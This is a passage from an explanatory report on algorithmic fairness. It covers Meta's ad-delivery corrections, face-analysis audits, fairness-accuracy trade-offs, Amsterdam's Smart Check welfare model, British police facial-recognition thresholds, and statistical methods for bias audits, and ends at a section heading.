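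VRS also makes advertisements reach fewer people. For the same budget, the VRS versions reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and advertisers paid 12.0% more to reach 1,000 people. Some users therefore lost the chance to see the advertisement, while Meta's income from a fixed budget need not have changed. In four of six tests with the hair product, both of the groups compared saw less of the advertisement. Philosophers and lawyers call this levelling down, because it brings groups closer together without making any of them better off. The paired versions went to different audiences to stop them bidding against each other, so competition from other advertisers may account for part of the difference.

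The extra cost was avoidable, at least on this scale. Imana and colleagues also split the $20 into four $5 campaigns, for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In the great majority of tests, this reached more people in every group than VRS did, and at a lower cost. Most advertisers could not split campaigns this way because they don't know their audience's race, but Meta could, using the estimates it already makes.

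The settlement's terms also leave gaps. They count impressions rather than people, so showing an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman could count as equal. The terms give a campaign with 1,000 impressions the same weight as one with a million. In a sample of about 33,000 political advertisements, the largest 19% received 79% of the impressions. If housing advertisements follow the same pattern, Meta could meet the 81% target for race while leaving most impressions uncorrected. There is no evidence that Meta exploits this gap.

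VRS corrects only for sex and estimated race, although the complaint also alleged discrimination by religion, disability, family status and national origin. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), a guide for lawyers and regulators from the advocacy group Upturn, argues that a proper remedy would cover every protected trait, count people instead of impressions, and let outsiders audit the results. Its criticisms of VRS rest mainly on Imana and colleagues' work, so they are not separate evidence.

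### Job and credit advertisements

Meta chose to extend VRS to job and credit advertisements, a plan it set out in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023). The settlement's targets do not apply to these advertisements. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair product advertisement as a job or credit advertisement, 55% to 60% of its audience was Black, much closer to the result without VRS than to the result under the housing label. Variance stayed above 10%. The test covered only one advertisement, with three repetitions, but it suggests that Meta applies a looser standard where no court has set one.

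Outsiders can test advertisements more easily than they can check who gets a job or a loan. They can buy a pair of $20 advertisements, but they can't easily submit thousands of loan applications before and after a bank changes its model. Lenders and employers hold the approval and hiring figures and have little reason to publish them for both periods. Without those figures, a drop in a vendor's own measure of bias is weak evidence that more people from the disadvantaged group were hired or approved.

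### Face analysis after Gender Shades

Public embarrassment seems to have achieved something similar to a court order in face analysis. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested commercial products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess a person's sex from a photograph. They used pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The products were wrong about lighter-skinned men less than 1% of the time, but far more often about darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test about a year later and added two companies that the original audit had left out:

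| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error rate, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies in the first audit had released new versions, which did better than the products of the two companies tested for the first time. The researchers ran both tests from outside on products that customers could buy, so the evidence of improvement does not depend on the companies' own claims. However, they used the same photographs each time, and a company that knew about the first test could have tuned its product to similar pictures. The photographs were also portraits of politicians, which are easier to analyse than most camera images.

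The improvement may not carry over to other uses of face software. Guessing someone's sex is a different task from finding that person among millions of photographs. When the National Physical Laboratory tested British police software in 2025, it still found far more false matches for Black and Asian people than for white people. This result does not contradict the earlier gains, because the test covered a different product line and measured a different error. But buyers need a test of the particular product and task.

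### Why these changes worked

The health-care bias was much easier to fix once researchers had traced it to the outcome the model was built to predict, because the manufacturer could change that outcome and keep the rest of the model. But a fix doesn't always require knowing the cause. Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS) offsets skew in ad delivery by adjusting bids, without changing the predictions that produce the skew.

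Outside pressure may matter more. Meta used the same system for housing and job advertisements, but in Imana and colleagues' tests, variance fell below 10% only when the advertisement was labelled as housing, the category with binding targets. In face analysis, companies that researchers had already named in public had lower error rates for darker-skinned women than Amazon and Kairos, which they had not named. Both comparisons are limited. The first rests on a single hair-product advertisement. In the second, Amazon and Kairos may also have been improving, since nobody tested them in 2017.

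A measurable target helps only if it measures the right thing. The health-care algorithm predicted cost well, but cost was the wrong target, even though it was easy to measure. Meta's targets relied on impressions, which are also easy to count, so it could meet every target while its advertisements reached fewer people.

Of these cases, Meta's offers the best evidence that an intervention changed what people received from a live system. The health-care study best explains the fault, but its improvements were measured on stored records. The face-analysis companies improved real products, but those gains were measured only on test photographs. Nobody in any of the three cases measured the most important benefits, such as whether more Black families found homes or more Black patients stayed out of hospital. The cases also cover only systems that outsiders could examine and chose to, so they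 are a poor guide to how often fairness interventions succeed elsewhere.

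## What do fairness interventions cost, and who bears the cost?

Meta's system gave housing advertisements a more even audience, but the same budget reached about 10% fewer people. Other interventions reduce accuracy or privacy, or cost money, and these burdens often fall on people who did not choose the intervention.

### Does fairness reduce accuracy?

If a developer has already found the most accurate available model, adding a fairness constraint cannot raise accuracy on the data the developer optimised for. If the constraint rules that model out, the best remaining model can at most match its accuracy.

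But the data may be wrong. In the earlier hiring example, managers underrated 10 capable people in group B, and the tool recommended none of them. Going by the managers' ratings, the tool makes 28 mistakes in 200 and is 86% accurate. If an intervention leads it to recommend those 10 people as well, its accuracy falls to 81% when measured against the ratings, but rises from 81% to 86% when measured against who can actually do the job. A developer relying on the ratings would record this improvement as a five-point loss.

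*Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) examines how much accuracy is lost in practice, using four programmes that could not help everyone who needed it. A Kansas county wanted to offer mental-health support to 500 people at risk of returning to jail. San Jose, California, had too few staff to inspect all 4,500 of its apartment buildings and similar properties each year. El Salvador's education ministry wanted to find the 10,000 pupils in one state most likely to drop out. The fourth programme was hypothetical, and would have advised American teachers whose online appeals for classroom money were likely to fail.

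Before any correction, the models identified people in need much more often in some groups than in others. In the Kansas case, the true positive rate was about 50% higher for white people, and the disparity in El Salvador was larger. The researchers used group thresholds to equalise these rates without adding places, and tested the thresholds on records from a later period. The rates came much closer together, and precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any of the four cases.

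The loss of precision was small because the people who gained places were almost as likely to need help as those who lost them. A correction like this takes places from the lowest-scoring people selected in one group and gives them to the highest-scoring people left out in another. Suppose it moves 50 of 500 places. If the people who lose a place each have a 50% chance of needing help and those who gain one have a 48% chance, the programme reaches one fewer person in need and precision falls by 0.2 percentage points. If those who gain a place had only a 20% chance, the programme would reach 15 fewer and precision would fall by 3 points. When places are scarce, many people just below the cut-off also need help, so the swaps reduce precision only slightly. Rodolfa and colleagues expect larger losses in programmes with more places, and where a model predicts much less well for one group, though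 they did not establish the cause.

These tests used past records and required only equal true positive rates. Other methods and stricter criteria can reduce performance more. Performance fell significantly in about half of the cases that Chen and colleagues compared, and equalized odds made the hiring tool less accurate. "Negligible" therefore fairly describes the performance loss from group thresholds in programmes with few places, but not from fairness interventions in general.

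Even a correction that leaves precision unchanged makes some people worse off. The Kansas county would still have 500 places, so giving one to a Black resident who would otherwise have missed out means taking it from someone else, who may need help just as much. That may well be right, given that the uncorrected models identified white people in need much more often than Black people in need. But average accuracy doesn't show this transfer, and officials should be ready to defend it to the people who lose places.

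### Levelling down

Levelling down makes one group worse off without benefiting anyone, unlike the Kansas programme, where one person's loss is another's gain. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) argues that many fairness measures lead to levelling down because they record only how performance is distributed between groups. A developer can then improve the score by making the better-served group worse off.

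Suppose software screens two groups for an eye disease, and 100 people in each group have it. The software finds 90 of them in group A and 70 in group B. The hospital has three ways to narrow the gap:

| | Cases found in A | Cases found in B | Gap | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present software | 90 | 70 | 20 | 160 |
| Raise A's threshold | 70 | 70 | 0 | 140 |
| Collect better images from B and retrain | 90 | 80 | 10 | 170 |
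| Lower B's threshold | 90 | 90 | 0 | 180 |

Judged by the gap alone, raising A's threshold beats retraining, although it leaves 30 more people undiagnosed.

An automatic method might equalise true positive rates by making one group worse off, though nobody would choose this on purpose. Suppose a hospital could equalise the rates for groups A and B by changing either group's threshold. Raising A's threshold misses 20 more ill people and spares 15 healthy people a needless appointment, a net increase of 5 mistakes. Lowering B's threshold finds 20 more ill people but calls in 60 more healthy ones, a net increase of 40. A method that minimises mistakes will therefore raise A's threshold. If the hospital instead counts a missed case as ten times as bad as a needless appointment, raising A's threshold adds 185 units of harm and lowering B's removes 140, so lowering B's becomes the better choice.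 Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell likewise want developers to start from the harms that people suffer.

One defence of strict equality is Hardt and colleagues' point that equalized odds pushes a company to predict better for the group it serves worst. This is persuasive for a lender, whose profits suffer until its predictions improve. It is much less so for a hospital, where the 20 undiagnosed people in A are harmed and may die before the predictions improve. Another defence is that unequal public services are unjust in themselves, even when equalising them helps nobody. Someone who believes this still needs to know how much worse off people will be, and *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* concludes that the field does not do the measurement or reporting needed to justify levelling down.

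A simple remedy is to set a minimum for every group. The hospital could require the software to find at least 80% of cases in each group and forbid any change that lowers a group's current rate. Lowering B's threshold or retraining the software would meet both requirements, but raising A's threshold would not, because it would lower A's rate. Under a stricter version, the hospital would choose the option that gives the worst-served group the best result, which here is lowering B's threshold.

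Minimums also have problems. The hospital needs a limit on needless appointments too, or it could meet any minimum by calling everyone in. Results for small groups are uncertain. With 100 cases, a measured rate of 80% has a standard error of 4 percentage points. And if the software cannot reach the minimum for some group, the hospital must withhold the software either from everyone or only from that group, and either choice leaves some people without its benefit. Even so, a minimum directs effort towards the people for whom the software works poorly.

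### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare model is unusually well documented because the city gave its code and test results to MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Their investigation appears in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) and in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

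Amsterdam had reason to be careful because a national algorithm had contributed to a scandal in which the Dutch state wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children, of childcare benefit fraud. The Dutch government resigned over it in 2021. In Amsterdam, caseworkers read each welfare application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworkers' first screening. It was meant to reduce the number of investigations and increase the share that found real errors. The city hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

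The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and previous benefits, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. For its fairness criterion it chose the share of all applicants in a group whom the model flagged wrongly, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports calculated several measures for the original model:

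| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants (the city's criterion) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not merit investigation (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated Dutch applicants worse by the last measure and non-Dutch applicants worse by the other three, though the size of the latter gap depends on the measure. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged when measured by the city's criterion, and 70% more likely when measured by the false positive rate.

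In 2022 the city tested the model on recent applications. Investigators rechecked the cases it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also checked its caseworkers, which few organisations do before they replace people with software. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

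To correct the model, the city reweighed the training data. Among applicants who had merited investigation, it gave less weight to those with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one, and it did the reverse among applicants who had not. On the test data, the two groups' shares of wrongly flagged applicants became almost equal. But the model had also been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other applicants, and reweighing substantially widened that gap (last row of the table). The city did not notice because it had not looked at whether applicants had children.

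The Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and advocates, persuaded the city to drop age and some other inputs from the model, but in March 2022 it called for an end to the project. It argued that screening every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that balancing the results by nationality could still leave migrant women, or migrant women in particular postcodes, worse off.

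From June to August 2023, the city ran a live pilot on nearly 1,600 applications. The bias came back in the opposite direction. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations and was hardly better than the caseworkers at identifying applications with errors.

Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra investigations to a threshold that suited the training data but was too low for ordinary applicants. More than half of the training cases had merited investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. A higher threshold would probably have fixed the problem. The reversed bias is harder to explain. The weights balanced the results for one set of applicants and may not have suited the next, and because the pilot was so small, chance may account for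 some of the difference. Published accounts also disagree about whether caseworkers reviewed the same applications during the pilot, so it is unclear how directly their results can be compared with the model's.

The project's manager wanted about another year of testing, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later said that an algorithm with such bias would have been very hard to justify. The city roughly estimated that it had spent €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte. Council member Elisabeth IJmker asked whether the money could have paid for more staff to help people in person.

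Amsterdam's decision to stop the project protected applicants from a model that did not work, but it also returned them to caseworkers who, by the city's own analysis, were biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, described the choice as "a bit like no decision". The city has promised a report on the caseworkers' bias but has postponed it several times. Applicants were therefore harmed by errors under both systems, but only the model had to pass a test to stay in use.

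### British police face searches

British police had a cheaper option than building a new model, since they could narrow the gap in false matches by changing one setting. The software scores each custody photograph for its similarity to the suspect's picture and returns those above a threshold. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested it on 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 photographs. Some searches were for people in the database and others for people who were not:

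| Threshold | Right person found: Asian | Black | White | False match when the person is absent: Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 11.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.4% | 99.2% | 98.7% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.04% |
| 0.85 | 99.2% | 96.8% | 96.9% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| 0.90 | 97.9% | 86.9% | 91.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The average for Black subjects combines very different rates for women and men. At a threshold of 0.80, the false match rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men.

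Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 removed every false match in the test, but it also made the software miss more people who were in the database, especially Black subjects. Whether that harms them depends on who is searching and why. A missed match can let a guilty person escape, but it can also delay an arrest for a victim or news of a missing relative for a family. An innocent person whose custody photograph is wrongly matched may have to answer to the police for somebody else's crime. On these figures, 0.85 looks like a good compromise, because the software found nearly all the right people and made very few false matches.

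Police would probably get worse results. The volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well lit, while police often search with stills from security cameras. Poor images tend to lower the similarity score even for the right person, so a high threshold will discard more correct matches in real use.

After a warning about the bias in September 2024, the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, according to council documents obtained by Liberty Investigates. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports about 25,000 searches a month. At that rate, the number returning a possible match would fall from 14,000 to 3,500 a month. The council reversed the order the following month, after forces complained.

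Those figures are weaker evidence of lost leads than they seem, because a possible match may be the wrong person. A threshold that removed only false matches would also reduce the share of searches with a result. To judge the loss, the council would need to know how many of the lost matches were correct and how many led to an arrest that other evidence supported. The documents reported so far do not include those numbers. It is also not known how many innocent people officers have questioned, although by November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches.

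The Home Office and the council would not disclose the threshold now in use. The Home Office says that, at the police's setting, the software finds the right person in more than 99% of searches for people in the database. In the laboratory's results, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the gap in false matches is wide.

The public learned of all this only in December 2025. In the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy commissioner of the ICO, the data protection regulator, said the office had heard about the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

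The Home Office's defence was that trained staff check every match and that officers look for other evidence before they act. Police inspectors examined these safeguards in 2026 and found that some investigators did not know a match is a lead rather than evidence, and that some acted without enough further checks, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage. The inspectors also found that the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. They counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74% of which returned at least one possible match, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026) by CaraComp, a company that sells face-comparison software. If the 74% and the earlier 56% cover the same kind of search, forces now get results more often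 than they did before the brief change in 2024.

Better software might avoid most of the trade-off. Police were using version 5.5 of the product when 5.9 was current, and the maker says its upgrades significantly reduced bias, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The Home Office has bought a different algorithm, from Idemia, and says police can use it at settings with no significant difference between groups. That is a modest claim, because a test of a few hundred people can miss real differences. With the old software at 0.85, the laboratory also found no significant differences in false matches, although the rate was 1.2% for Black women and 0.0% for white women.

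In November 2026, the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) set out plans for a law on police use of face recognition and an independent body to enforce standards. Such a body could require forces to publish their threshold and the resulting error rates, so that people outside the police could judge a change like the one in 2024.

### Privacy and the measurement of bias

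Amsterdam kept nationality out of Smart Check's inputs but needed the data to find the bias and set the weights. Like most fairness interventions, this required holding information that people may not want an employer or a welfare office to have. After the childcare benefits scandal, migrants in the Netherlands had good reason to doubt that officials would use such records only to help them.

Asking for consent respects that doubt, but it limits what a test can measure. The National Physical Laboratory searched for 401 people who had agreed to the use of their pictures and personal details. They came from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets, and only 111 were Black. The false match rate of 5.5% for Black subjects therefore has a standard error of 1.5 points. Volunteers may also differ from the people a system is usually used on, and those who trust an institution least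 are probably the least likely to take part.

Auditors can also test a system without taking the data from its owner. European data protection law prevented Amsterdam from giving reporters individual records, so the reporters designed tests, and the city ran them and returned only the totals. This is how the reporters discovered the bias against parents. The process was slow, though, and they had to trust the city's figures. When the city repeated parts of the analysis, it could not fully reproduce its own results, although the reporters saw no sign that anyone had altered them.

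Totals can still reveal something about individuals if the groups are small. To check de Zwart's worry about migrant women in particular postcodes, the city would have to link sex, nationality and address, and some of the resulting groups might contain only a few people. Adding random noise to the counts, as Meta does, makes individuals harder to identify but also makes bias harder to measure. If a system wrongly flags 12 of 100 people in one group and 8 of 100 in another, noise could change these counts to 9 and 11, making the second group appear worse treated. Noise of this size would hardly matter in large groups, so the loss of accuracy mainly affects small minorities.

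Auditors can sometimes estimate a person's missing trait instead of asking for it, but a wrong guess adds another error, and people may also object to the guess. It is safer to store the trait separately from the case files, let only the testers use it, and delete it when they finish.

Leaving bias unmeasured also harms many of the same people. Rotterdam eventually suspended its welfare model, but it told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups too often. When the reporters examined the model in 2023, they found it biased against groups including women, parents and people who were not native Dutch speakers.

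## How is a deployed system audited?

A bias audit is a structured test of whether a system treats groups unequally by a stated criterion. Such an audit could have shown Rotterdam how its welfare model treated different groups. The arithmetic is usually simple, and most of the effort goes into deciding what to measure, getting the records and finding the cause of any gap.

### From question to repair

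Take an employer that screens applicants for warehouse jobs with a vendor's tool. A full audit would go through these steps:

1. Define the decision and the people it affects. The decision may be the tool's recommendation or the recruiter's invitation to interview. People who gave up halfway through the online assessment may belong in the audit too, though a list of completed applications leaves them out.
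2. Choose the groups to compare, the fairness criterion and the tolerance, which is the largest gap the auditor will accept.
3. Obtain the data. Selection rates require only the tool's decisions and each applicant's group. True positive rates also require a record of who was qualified.
4. Run the test and work out whether chance could explain the gap.
5. Trace the cause.
6. Report the method, the results and any groups that were too small to test.
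7. Repair the fault.
8. Retest on fresh data, including the groups that passed the first time. Amsterdam's repair balanced its results by nationality but widened the gap for parents.
9. Monitor the system in use, because the applicants, the jobs and the software all change.

The auditor should choose the fairness criterion and error tolerance before seeing any results. Because fairness criteria conflict, someone who sees the results first can often find one that the system meets. A draft European standard, prEN 18283, would require developers to justify a measure for each risk and set their error tolerances before testing, according to *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means* (Napolitano, 2026).

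The right test also depends on what the auditor will do with the result. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) distinguishes certifying a violation from screening for possible ones. An auditor accusing a company of breaking a rule needs strong evidence that the gap exceeds the tolerance. An auditor choosing which of 200 systems to inspect more closely should worry more about missing a bad one, since a false alarm leads only to a second look.

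Finding a gap between groups is easier than tracing its cause. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes a method that examines one decision at a time by changing the protected traits in an applicant's record to those of the advantaged group. It rescores the record and flags the case if the decision flips. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a woman scores 0.46. If changing "female" to "male" raises her score to 0.53, the tool rejected her because of her recorded sex. The method ranks the flagged cases by how much the score changed, so that reviewers can start with the largest changes.

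But this test finds only the direct effect of the recorded trait. If the vendor has deleted sex from the data, no score will change, although the tool may still penalise career breaks or part-time work. To find such proxies, the auditor has to vary those inputs as well. Measuring the gap at each stage, from application to score to interview, also helps, because the gap may come from the recruiters who use the tool rather than from the tool itself. If the recorded outcome is the problem, as it was in the American health-care algorithm, the auditor needs a second measure of the outcome to compare it with.

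### Who does the audit, and what can they see?

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, divide access into several kinds. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, and white-box access opens the whole model, including its weights, the numbers it learned in training. "Outside-the-box" access covers everything around the model, such as training data, documents, details of its deployment and the company's own test results. For a fairness audit, the log of past decisions deserves a row of its own:

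| Access | What an auditor can do with it | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries from outside | Send matched inputs and compare the answers | Who really applies, and what happens to them |
| Decision logs with group data | Calculate selection rates, and error rates if the log includes outcomes | Why the rates differ |
| The model itself | Find which inputs or internal features move the score | Whether the training labels were sound, and how staff use the score |
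| Training data, documents and internal tests | Check the choice of outcome, labels and threshold | How the system behaves now, unless the auditor can also test it |

More access to the model does not always make a fairness audit better. To calculate the selection rate for real applicants, an auditor needs the decision log, not the model's weights. Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault in the health-care algorithm using its inputs, its scores and patients' later records, without examining the model's internal workings.

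Access usually depends on who does the audit. A company's own staff can see nearly everything and can fix a fault before release, but their employer decides what they test and whether the findings are disclosed. Commissioned auditors see what the contract allows. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) reports that auditors had grey-box access in an audit of pymetrics' hiring software, which pymetrics funded. The client may also limit the scope, as when Guidehouse checked Meta's advertising figures using totals that Meta supplied. Independent researchers and journalists choose their own questions and publish the answers, but they often have to rely on black-box queries. Danaé Metaxa, a computer scientist who co-wrote a book on the subject, even defines an AI audit as a way to understand a system "without direct access to the internals" (Scheffler, 2026, *Opening AI's black box*).

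*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that no single group sees the whole system. Internal teams know the model best, while outsiders often notice behaviour that controlled tests miss. An audit is probably most informative when an independent auditor has access to inside data. Bommasani and colleagues had this access for their hiring study, under an agreement that did not let the vendor edit or veto the findings. But such access requires the company's consent, and companies with something to hide have the least reason to give it.

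### The standard American test

US guidance on hiring uses a two-part test for adverse impact. First, the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, must be below 0.8 (the four-fifths rule). Second, the difference between the two rates must be statistically significant, meaning that it is too large to attribute to chance.

Suppose the warehouse tool recommends 120 of 200 applicants in group A and 45 of 100 in group B. The selection rates are 60% and 45%, so the impact ratio is 0.45/0.60 = 0.75, which is below 0.8. For the other part of the test, the auditor first calculates the selection rate for everyone together:

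p = (120 + 45)/(200 + 100) = 0.55

and then divides the gap by the amount that chance would typically produce in samples of this size:

z = (0.60 − 0.45)/√[0.55 × 0.45 × (1/200 + 1/100)] ≈ 2.46

A z of at least 1.96 counts as significant because, if the tool treated the groups alike, chance would produce a gap that large only 5% of the time. For the tool's z of 2.46, the figure is 1.4%, so the tool shows adverse impact on group B.

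If only 60 people apply, and the tool recommends 24 of 40 in A and 9 of 20 in B, the rates and the ratio are the same as before, but z falls to about 1.10. Chance would produce a gap at least this large about 27% of the time, so the tool no longer meets the definition of adverse impact.

The smaller employer's tool could still be unfair. If its true selection rates were 60% and 45%, an audit of 60 applicants would have only about a 20% chance of finding a significant gap. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 390 applicants, split between the groups in the same proportions. Following US guidance, Bommasani and colleagues excluded positions where fewer than 30 applicants gave their race. That minimum removes the least reliable results but is far too low to ensure that an audit will detect a serious gap.

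Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, object to treating a non-significant result as a pass. They propose three verdicts: pass, fail and insufficient information. To pass, a company has to show that its gap is within the tolerance, so a small sample no longer helps it. The table applies the same idea to impact ratios. A tool passes if the whole range of plausible values for its true ratio (the 95% confidence interval) is above 0.8, and fails if all of it is below.

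| Selected in A | Selected in B | Impact ratio | z | Plausible range | US test | Three-verdict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 of 40 | 9 of 20 | 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.43 to 1.30 | No adverse impact | Insufficient information |
| 120 of 200 | 45 of 100 | 0.75 | 2.46 | 0.59 to 0.96 | Adverse impact | Insufficient information |
| 2,400 of 4,000 | 900 of 2,000 | 0.75 | 11.0 | 0.71 to 0.79 | Adverse impact | Fail |
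| 6,000 of 10,000 | 5,800 of 10,000 | 0.97 | 2.88 | 0.94 to 0.99 | No adverse impact | Pass |

The two rules disagree about the tool with 300 applicants. Its z value shows only that the gap is probably not due to chance, and the true ratio could still be above 0.8. The last row shows why the American test has two parts. With 20,000 applicants, even a gap of two percentage points is statistically significant, though few people would call it serious.

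### Testing many positions

A vendor's tool may screen for hundreds of positions, and each needs its own test. If an auditor tests 100 positions where the tool treats both groups alike, about five will show a significant gap by chance at the 5% level. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction limits these false alarms. The auditor converts each z into a p-value, the probability that chance would produce a gap at least as large, and ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. With ten positions, the limit for the smallest p-value is 0.05 × 1/10 = 0.005, for the next 0.05 × 2/10 = 0.010, and so on. The auditor finds the largest p-value within its limit, then flags the position it belongs to and every position with a smaller p-value.

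Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.008, 0.014, 0.030 and 0.040, and the others are above 0.05. Without the correction, the auditor would flag all five positions. With it, the limits are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025, so the auditor flags only the first three. The p-value of 0.014 matches the tool that recommended 120 of 200 and 45 of 100. If it were the smallest, its limit would be 0.005 and the auditor would not flag that position. The evidence about the tool would be the same, but the result would be more likely to be a false alarm from testing many positions.

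The correction keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5% or less, but it misses some real gaps. In Bommasani and colleagues' data, it reduced the share of positions flagged for adverse impact on Black applicants from 17.6% to 10.6%. They note that the uncorrected results may matter just as much for enforcement, because a regulator may investigate individual employers whose positions show adverse impact.

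### Prices and other continuous results

A car insurer gives nearly everyone a quote, so an auditor compares prices instead of selection rates. The usual method is a regression, which estimates how much prices differ between groups after allowing for legitimate factors such as accident risk. Huang and Hooker argue that auditors miscalculate the uncertainty in these estimates. The standard formula assumes random noise in each price, but a pricing algorithm returns the same price for the same customer every time. The regression's predictions differ from the actual prices because the auditor's equation is simpler than the algorithm's.

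The error matters most when auditors look for proxies. To check whether a factor such as a credit score acts as a proxy for race, an auditor can run the regression with and without race and see whether the weight on the credit score changes. Both regressions use the same prices, so their estimation errors tend to move together. The standard formula treats these errors as independent, so it overstates the uncertainty in the change. Huang and Hooker applied both formulas to quotes from 34 car insurers in Illinois. The standard formula flagged none of the insurers, while the corrected one showed a significant change at all 34. At 16 of them, the change also exceeded the tolerance.

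Every insurer also charged $34 to $158 a year more in mostly minority postcodes than in white postcodes with comparable risk. Huang and Hooker present this as an illustration, not a finding against any one company, because they had data on postcodes rather than individual customers and had to estimate race.

### When race or sex is missing

The simplest way to learn applicants' race or sex is to ask them, but many do not answer, and some employers do not let the vendor ask. Race was missing for about 60% of the applicants whom Bommasani and colleagues studied. They expect that the missing data made them understate the problem, partly because positions with too few answers dropped out of the analysis.

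Missing answers can also distort the selection rates. In the earlier example, the tool recommended 45 of 100 people in group B. If only 40 of those 100 people state their group, and 24 of the 40 were recommended, the measured rate for B is 60%, the same as for A, so the audit shows no gap. This could happen if confident, well-qualified applicants are more willing to answer.

Auditors who can't ask often infer. A common American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines a person's surname with their address. Take two groups for simplicity, and suppose that 60% of people with a certain surname are Black and 40% are white. The person lives in a neighbourhood that is home to 2 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 white Americans. The probability that the person is Black is then

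(0.6 × 2)/(0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1) = 75%

If an applicant has an estimated 75% chance of being Black and a 25% chance of being white, the auditor can assign them to the more likely group or count them in both groups, weighted by those probabilities.

Wrong guesses can hide a real gap. Suppose an auditor of the same tool guesses wrongly for 20% of the people in each group:

| | People | Recommended | Selection rate |
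|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled A (160 from A, 20 from B) | 180 | 96 + 9 = 105 | 58.3% |
| Labelled B (80 from B, 40 from A) | 120 | 36 + 24 = 60 | 50.0% |

The impact ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.86 and z falls from 2.46 to 1.42, so the unchanged tool now passes both parts of the American test.

In this example the mistakes are unrelated to the tool's decisions, so they pull the two rates together. Real mistakes may be related to the decisions, and then they may not narrow the gap. The method tends to count Black people in mostly white neighbourhoods as white. If those people are also richer and more likely to get a recommendation, the people it correctly labels as Black will be poorer than Black applicants as a whole, and the measured gap may be too wide. Huang and Hooker also warn that using estimated race in regressions biases the measured gap.

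Surnames are a poor guide to race when groups share them, as many Black and white Americans do, and people may change theirs when they marry. First names are a better guide to sex, but Andrea is usually a man in Italy and a woman in Germany, and no one can tell from a name that someone is non-binary. An auditor can check the method by asking a random sample of people their race or sex and comparing their answers with the guesses. If the sample showed the mix in the table, the auditor could solve two equations to recover the true rates of 60% and 45%. That works only if the sample is large enough and the people in it are willing to answer.

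### Paired applications

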